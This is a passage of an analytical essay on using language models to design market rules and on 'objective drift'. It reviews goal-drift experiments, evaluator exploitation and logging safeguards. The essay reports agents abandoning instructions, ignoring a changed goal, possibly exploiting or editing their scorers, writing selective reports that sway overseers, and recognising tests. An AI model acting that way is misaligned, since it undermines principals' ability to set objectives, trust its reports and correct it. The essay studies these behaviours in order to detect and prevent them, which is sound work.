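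Residents' ballots determine which projects a rule funds, but the researchers chose to score the rules themselves on how well they maximise welfare while meeting a minimum level of fairness. Because the penalty for missing that minimum is all or nothing, fairness beyond it does not raise a rule's score. A city that wanted more fairness would have to raise the minimum or change the scoring.

*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) uses the same division of labour for simulated hospitals. Each candidate policy is a readable program that sets administrative rules. A separate evaluator scores the program after providers adapt to it, subject to limits on safety and access to care.

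### Rules in plain English

A rule does not have to be code if language models are going to follow it. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved short lists of written rules, which they call constitutions, for six AI agents on a small grid. Two teams of three gather materials over 40 turns, one to build a shelter and the other a market. Agents can also send messages, steal and attack. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminates whoever has contributed least. The score is

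max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C),

where P is progress on the two buildings, V is the fraction of agents who survive, and C is the frequency of aggression.

An open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, played the agents and proposed changes to their set of rules, or constitution. The best evolved constitution scored 0.556 on average, close to the maximum of 0.6. Three rules to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and a constitution that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in one attempt scored 0.332. The evolved constitution starts with an instruction to immediately deposit any materials the team needs. Under it, messages and other social acts made up less than 1 per cent of actions, compared with 62 per cent under the three rules.

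Kumar and colleagues present this as cooperation that the search discovered without explicit guidance, but their score included a penalty for aggression. It also included a survival term meant to protect the worst-off agents. The simulation eliminates four of the six agents whatever they do, so under every constitution except a purely aggressive one, the survival rate was one third and the term added 0.1 to the score. In practice, the search was selecting constitutions for production and low aggression, and the weakest agents counted for less than someone reading only the formula would think.

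The comparison with Claude is also somewhat unclear. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without giving the scoring formula. Claude therefore had to guess what a good society would be, while the evolutionary search received a score for every constitution it tried. Claude's lower result may partly reflect that guess.

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes revising rules through written criticism. One language model writes the rules for a group of cooperating agents, and another looks for loopholes. A simulation measures the damage from the best attack and adds penalties if agents could gain by being dishonest or lose by taking part honestly. A third model reads the record, explains which wording made the attack possible and suggests an edit. The revised rules must also perform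 at most slightly worse than the previous version against each attack in the archive.

They have not yet reported results for this part of their design. In their proposal, people decide what counts as a loss and the simulation measures it, but the language model decides what caused it. A mistaken diagnosis could lead to an edit that needlessly restricts honest agents. The tests against old attacks would not catch this unless the simulation counted such restrictions as a loss.

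### Where a model's own aims could enter

*MILP-Evo* (2026), which evolves software for solving optimisation problems, describes the usual arrangement, in which the language model proposes programs and "an evaluator supplies the selection pressure". *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the evaluator in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs for mathematics and computing, is a fixed piece of ordinary code. This favours the principal, because a rule survives only if it scores well with an evaluator outside the model. A model could still add aims through habits from its training data, through its reading of vague instructions, or by exploiting the evaluator.

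There is good evidence that language models have habits when they write rules. Liu and colleagues noticed that the models kept using mathematical functions common in AI code, such as sigmoids (S-shaped curves) and convolutions, even though the task was to design markets. They suggest that a model trained on less of this code might do better. Claude's constitution for the grid encouraged agents to communicate, and they spent more than half of their actions doing so. But neither experiment shows a model favouring sellers over buyers, or one group of agents over another. Researchers could look for such a preference by asking several models to maximise the same score and comparing who benefits from the rules that tie for the highest score.

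Vague instructions had a larger measured effect. Agents told to be helpful often stopped to broadcast their position instead of delivering materials, and the same three rules scored from 0.15 to 0.35 across runs. The evolved rules scored between 0.55 and 0.57.

The effect of a model's interpretation depends on when the model makes it. The prompt for the refund problem mentions that refunds improve fairness, although the score measures only their total. If DeepSeek-V3 had taken this as a request for equal refunds, it might have proposed them, but the search would have kept them only if the total was also high. Agents living under a written constitution interpret its words again at every turn, so no such filter exists for them.

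The evidence that models exploit scorers is weaker. In some runs, Liu and colleagues' search found Myerson's formula and then replaced it with one that scored slightly higher on a random sample of 3,000 cases but was worse in theory. Scoring on several distributions at once did not fix this, because the search could also overfit to the combined score. The price learned from an unrepresentative sample of ten buyers was the same kind of error. GPT-3.5-Turbo had no information about which cases were in the sample, so the result can be explained without any intention on the model's part, because the search kept functions that scored well by chance.

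Liu and colleagues, Thach and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues report no cases of a language model deliberately cheating its scorer. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a reason to protect scorers in general, but it is not evidence about market design.

A model that can only submit one function has few opportunities to cheat. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) instead uses a persistent agent that runs its own experiments between formal evaluations. The agent can find and correct mistakes before it submits anything, which could produce better rules, but it could also learn where the evaluator is weak. Anyone who used such a system to design a market would therefore have more reason to run the final test on fresh cases, with an evaluator the agent had never used.

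### What readers can and cannot see

Liu and colleagues argue that readable rules are safer than neural networks because people can test and validate them before using them. Kumar and colleagues make a similar claim about written constitutions. Some of the rules published by these researchers and others show how much people can learn about a rule by reading it.

One LLMRule formula ranks projects by

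√(approval rate) / (1 + cost/budget).

The rule's English description calls it a geometric mean of approval and cost, but the code takes the square root of the approval rate alone. This can change which project comes first. Suppose 64 per cent of voters approve a sports hall that would use 60 per cent of the budget, and 36 per cent approve a footpath that would use 10 per cent. The code gives the hall 0.50 and the footpath about 0.55, so the footpath comes first. A true geometric mean of the approval rate and 1/(1 + cost/budget) would give the hall 0.63 and the footpath 0.57, putting the hall first. A councillor who read only the description would misunderstand the rule, but could find the mistake by checking the code with a calculator.

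Reading also exposes a probable misprint in the auction research. For a single buyer, Liu and colleagues print the function v·f(v) − F(v) + 1 and describe it as equivalent to Myerson's formula. Multiplying his formula by f(v) gives v·f(v) + F(v) − 1, so two of the signs are reversed. The printed function is never negative, so a seller using it would never refuse a sale, even to someone offering almost nothing. Readable code still needs somebody to check it, since this mistake appeared in a paper by specialists.

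The model's function can be misleading on its own, because the fixing rule changes what it does. The function with the gap between bids looks like a flexible minimum price, and a comment in its code labels part of it a "correlation factor". A reader would have to work through the fixing rule to see that the result is a second-price auction that turns away good customers whenever their rival bids too little.

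Another of the printed functions uses a sigmoid and always chooses the same winner as an auction with a minimum price of 0.5. Liu and colleagues report that it performed better because the fixing rule gave it different payments. But the printed fixing rule depends only on who wins at each bid, so two functions that always choose the same winner should get the same payments. Either the functions differ somewhere, or the software that produced the results differs from the printed code. Running both functions on the same bids would show which explanation is right.

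Readable code that imitates a neural network is also an incomplete guide to it. In the refund problem, the code returned 0.592 and the network 0.625, so the code lacks some of what made the network successful. A company that used the network but published the code as an explanation could leave out the behaviour that a participant wanted to challenge.

Most importantly for the principal, a rule's code does not include the score used to select it. The budgeting formula contains no fairness threshold, and the evolved constitution does not reveal that the survival term had no effect. To stay in charge, a principal must therefore also read the evaluation function and the fixing rule. This is realistic for an auction, since Liu and colleagues' example fits all three parts into fewer than 40 lines. It is much harder for a constitution, because its effect depends on how a language model interprets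 it, which nobody can tell from the text.

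## Can the objective change during optimisation?

A principal who reads an evaluation function learns what the search rewards at that time. But a search may run for weeks, and Taobao's system can produce a new live auction model within 20 minutes, so the principal also needs to know whether later rules are still optimised for the same objective.

Objective drift is a change, not authorised by the principal, in what the design process is in effect optimising. People often use "drift" for other problems too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that work on long tasks, distinguishes an agent whose actions become less correct from one whose objective silently shifts. In market design, at least five situations can go by the name:

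| What happens | Example | Objective drift? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed score never matched the intention | The auction search whose simulated bidders cannot leave | No, because nothing changed |
| The score's weights change in training | RegretNet's rising penalty on regret | No, if the designers chose how the weights change |
| The market changes but the objective does not | High-value buyers become rarer | No |
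| The principal revises the objective after seeing results | Sandholm's team starts counting wasted payments as a loss | No, because the principal authorised it |
| The designer system alters or influences its own objective | An agent edits the program that scores its rules | Yes, unless the principal asked for this |

A score that was wrong from the start, as in reward hacking, can do as much harm as drift. *SpecBench* (2026), which measures reward hacking by coding agents, mentions both as concerns about systems that repeatedly revise their own code. Fixing reward hacking requires rewriting the score, but when the objective has drifted, the original score may be fine, and somebody has to find out what replaced it.

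### New weights and new objectives

Changing weights are harmless if they serve a fixed target, as RegretNet's multipliers do. *RF-Agent* (2026) has a language model rewrite the whole reward function used to train another program. The model may add, remove or reweight parts of the reward, but the reward is only a means to the goal the model is given, which is a higher score on a separate task.

In *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), the objectives change from one generation to the next, and there is no separate task score. One language model decides what kinds of behaviour to explore, and another writes reward functions to encourage them. The system trains a policy on each new reward, and keeps the reward if that policy scores higher on it than every other policy in the population and higher than random behaviour.

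This still isn't objective drift, because Bolouri and colleagues wanted a system that invents objectives and wrote the test that decides which ones survive. They tried it on a card game and three simulated control tasks, not on markets. The same behaviour would be drift if a theatre asked for the ticket prices with the highest revenue and its contractor used such a system without telling the theatre.

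### The same objective in a different market

In the earlier pricing problem, a seller who wants revenue charges 3 and earns 1.5 on average. Suppose the share of high-value buyers then falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The two prices now earn

- price 3: 3 × 1/4 = 0.75;
- price 1: 1 × 1 = 1.

The old rule no longer meets the objective, even though the objective is the same. The seller needs to update the prior and run the search again, which will return a price of 1.

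A price of 1 is now best for both objectives, with welfare at 1.5 compared with 0.75 at a price of 3. Somebody who saw only the price fall from 3 to 1 could easily conclude that the seller had begun to care about welfare, since 1 was the welfare-maximising price in the original market. A change in the rules is therefore weak evidence of a change in the objective, and unchanged rules don't show that the objective has stayed the same.

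The rules may also cause the change in the market. If a seller's high prices drive the keenest theatre-goers to a rival, the share of high-value buyers falls. A search that treats this share as fixed will not account for the fall, even though its objective has not changed.

### Who may revise an objective

Principals often discover what they want by looking at results, as Sandholm and his colleagues did with the voters' wasted payments. Not every revision of the objective should count as drift, because some revisions correct mistakes that the principal learned about from the results.

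Whether a change to the objective counts as drift depends on whether the person who makes it has the authority to do so. Suppose a theatre tells its contractor to put a weight of 0.4 on revenue and 0.6 on welfare. With equal numbers of high-value and low-value buyers, the best price is 1. If the contractor quietly raises the weight on revenue to 0.6 to improve next month's figures, the price rises to 3. This is objective drift, even though a person caused it and the software worked correctly. If the theatre's board had approved the same change, it would not be drift. Buyers would face the same price in both cases and might object equally strongly, but their objection to the board's decision would be about who should control the objective.

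Influencing the people who set the objective is harder to classify than editing it directly. Suppose a language model designs the prices and also writes the monthly report. The report shows that a price of 3 earns more but leaves out what buyers lose, and the board then votes to put more weight on revenue. The board authorised the change, but the model's selective report led it to do so. The approval is probably genuine if the board could easily have got the missing figures elsewhere. If the model controlled everything the board saw, the vote is only weak evidence that the new objective is the board's own. Elected planners in the LLM Economist can similarly try to persuade voters, although the welfare formula in that system stays fixed.

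### A market tuned one part at a time

A market can also depart from its declared objective because its parts have objectives of their own. In *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from November, the researchers argue for designing all the parts together. They want to find the rules θ that maximise

J(θ, π*(θ)), subject to U_h(θ, π*(θ)) ≥ L_h for every person h.

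J is the declared objective for the whole market, and π*(θ) is how people and AI agents come to behave under the rules. U_h is the outcome for person h, and L_h is a floor, such as that person's outcome in the existing market.

The test used a simulated prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price acts as a forecast. Each simulated world had up to 60 contracts on whether a dataset would come out within 12 days. A sponsor with a fixed budget paid for a monitor to find evidence, a market maker to keep trading possible, and a reviewer to settle contracts. The traders were ten people with strong AI agents, ten with weak ones, and ten slow traders.

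J adds up how much more accurate the final prices were than the starting estimates, measured by squared error, then subtracts 0.5 for every contract that the reviewer settled wrongly. If a contract's estimate starts at 0.5, its price ends at 0.8 and the dataset is released, the contract adds 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21.

When each part maximised its own objective, such as reports for the monitor or trading volume for the exchange, J averaged 2.62 over 40 worlds not used for tuning. Tuning all the parts for J under the same budget raised the average to 4.69, a gain of 79 per cent, and improved J in 37 of the 40 worlds.

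The explanation for the gain that Chen and colleagues wrote down before running the simulation turned out to be wrong. They expected evidence to replace some of the reviewer's work, so that tuning the monitor and reviewer together would help more as evidence became more useful for settling contracts. Instead, the benefit of tuning them together fell from 3.0 to −0.3.

Essentially all of the improvement came from changing the trading rule. Under continuous trading, fast agents could act before slow traders. Collecting orders into batches and clearing each batch at one price raised J from 2.53 to 4.69. But the researchers had assumed that an exchange left to itself would choose continuous trading, and without that assumption the gain might have been much smaller.

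When the sponsor paid for every report instead of only for new evidence, the monitor could profit by reposting old news, which used up the reviewer's effort. Wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per world. The researchers acknowledge that they largely built this effect into the simulation.

The small change in J is more surprising. J was 2.71 with pay for new evidence and 2.62 with pay per report. The additional wrong settlements lowered J by about 0.71 points, so the accuracy part of the score must have been about 0.62 higher under pay per report. A sponsor who watched only J would hardly have noticed that errors had nearly tripled.

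The monitor's pay stayed the same throughout each run, so none of this is drift. Drift would occur if a contractor switched from paying for evidence to paying per report without telling the sponsor. Part of the market would then serve a different objective, even though the formula for J had not changed.

The simulation also gave people less protection than the formula specifies. It required only that slow traders' average profit be at least −2, so an individual could lose much more. Batch clearing raised their average profit from −3.4 to 9.2 when the AI agents were simple programs. In six worlds where Claude models read the news for the agents, batch clearing raised J every time but lowered slow traders' profit by an average of 0.83. A floor that holds for one set of participants may therefore need checking again when the participants change.

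### Goal drift in language-model agents

So far, the clearest experiments on whether an AI system departs from a stated goal come from outside market design. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in their *Technical Report* on goal drift, had language models manage shares for a fictional investment firm. The instructions gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news and emails favouring the opposite goal, such as profit, but no explicit instruction to change.

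The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent invests according to its goal. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. The researchers tested four models, using 20 random seeds for each setting. With a simple statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. Telling the agent to pursue only its goal and ignore the other greatly reduced drift.

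In another version, agents had instructions to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Agents were more likely to keep shares that no longer fitted the goal than to buy new ones that did not fit. Arike and colleagues suspect that models copy patterns from their earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

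Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. All resisted 30 quarters of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a simulated emergency department, where agents sorted a queue of patients, most models recovered after taking over, so the problem depends heavily on the task.

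Coding agents are a closer comparison, because a rule-writing model also produces code. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), three models each completed 12 programming tasks under a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. Comments in the existing code contained arguments for the opposite value. The researchers ran each setting ten times.

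Agents were instructed to make a payment service faster by skipping a repeated security check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it broke the instruction in every run. Agents told to put security first drifted little in the other direction. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents are more likely to abandon an instruction that conflicts with values they learned in training. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, moving away from privacy when given comments in favour of more useful data. Some violations without any pressure may have been mistakes.

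Many people would prefer GPT-5 mini's code, with its extra security checks, but the change still counts as drift because whoever gave the instruction had not authorised it. A principal may be glad that an agent refuses a bad instruction, but would usually want the agent to say so openly.

### How much carries over to designing rules

These experiments do not show that a language model would drift while designing an auction. The stock-trading agents traded in a market with fixed rules and chose between two opposite goals under constant pressure. The coding experiments used small codebases and somewhat contrived instructions. Most of the tested models are now old.

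The biggest difference is that the auction and budgeting searches use an outside evaluator. If the model began to propose rules that favoured small bidders when the score counted only revenue, the search would discard those rules. This drift would mostly waste time, or affect the choice between rules with equal scores. It would matter much more if the agent could edit the evaluator, or if it put rules into use without any outside score.

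The values stated in an agent's instructions can affect its designs even when the scoring stays the same. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026), Claude Opus 5 repeatedly improved programs for six tasks. The researchers varied only a short statement of values in its instructions and ran each version ten times per task. An agent told to prefer bold changes beat one with no stated values in roughly 69 per cent of comparisons between runs, while one told to be cautious won a little over a third. The programs also differed in size and approach.

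When the researchers let agents revise their own statements of values, the best-performing values did worse and the worst did better, although the task's scoring had not changed. An agent that can rewrite its statement can therefore influence the choices that the score leaves open. In the main experiment, the software restored the original statement before every session, which would be a sensible precaution for a market designer too.

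The agents kept their old shares, which also suggests looking for similar behaviour in markets. An agent given a new objective might write suitable new rules but leave an old entry fee in place.

### A test for the principal

To check for drift in the objective, a principal could change the stated objective and see whether the rules change with it, have an independent evaluator rescore the rules, and log every change to the weights, priors and constraints.

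The first check should use a copy of the system to avoid affecting real participants. In the original pricing problem, lowering the weight on revenue from 0.8 to 0.2 should move the price from 3 to 1. Menon and colleagues ran a similar test on their trading agents, changing the goal in the instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, although a version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched. If a system doesn't switch, testing a fresh copy would help show whether its history is the cause, as in the earlier test of correcting the score.

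The check is uninformative if the same rule is best under both objectives. When only a quarter of buyers are high-value, a price of 1 is best at every weight, so a system that ignored the weights would choose the same price as one that used them. The principal has to pick a test market in which the best rule changes with the objective. Even then, the check can miss a flaw that affects every version of the score, such as a poor estimate of regret. A language model might also recognise the test and behave differently, and Menon and colleagues saw signs of such awareness in some transcripts.

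An independent evaluator can catch some of these flaws. It should calculate the stated objective with separate code and fresh data, and the designer system should have no access to the evaluator. Liang and colleagues kept their final scorer and its data outside the agent's workspace for this reason. For a neural auction, the evaluator should use a different method to search for profitable lies, since the guided search found regret that RegretFormer's own test had missed.

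But an evaluator can share the designer system's assumptions. If both assume that half the buyers are high-value when the true share is a quarter, both will overestimate what a price of 3 earns. A single total can also hide a change, as J did when wrong settlements nearly tripled, so the evaluator should report each part of the score separately. Even then, it cannot find a harm that nobody has thought to measure.

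A log is the best way to tell authorised revisions from drift. It should record the old and new values, who made the change, and who approved it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that in an evolving system, a one-line change to the scoring function affects every later generation. Priors need the same attention as weights, because entering a false figure for the share of high-value buyers can also change the price.

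A language model that works for a long time may lose its original instructions, so logging them isn't enough. When an agent's working text gets too long, the software usually replaces it with a summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, using programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. In real coding sessions, summaries lost 36.8 per cent of users' instructions about what to leave alone, but only 6.2 per cent of their requests for features.

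A market designer could lose the instruction "do not charge different prices by postcode" in the same way, while keeping the instruction to raise revenue. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first summary, and they did not find that lost rules caused it. Still, the principal should put constraints in the evaluator's code where possible and log the model's instructions after every summary.

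A log cannot record changes that nobody makes deliberately. It will have no entry when high-value buyers leave the market, and it may have none when a vendor updates the language model that interprets the rules. It also shows only that somebody approved a change, so the principal has to decide in advance who has the authority to approve changes.

Suppose the theatre's price stays at 3 and revenue falls by half. If the log records no changes and fresh data show fewer high-value buyers, the market has probably changed. If half of buyers are still high-value and the log records an unapproved change, the theatre should investigate that change first. If the market is the same and the log records no changes, the theatre should check the sales data for errors before it blames the designer system, because a price of 3 still maximises revenue.
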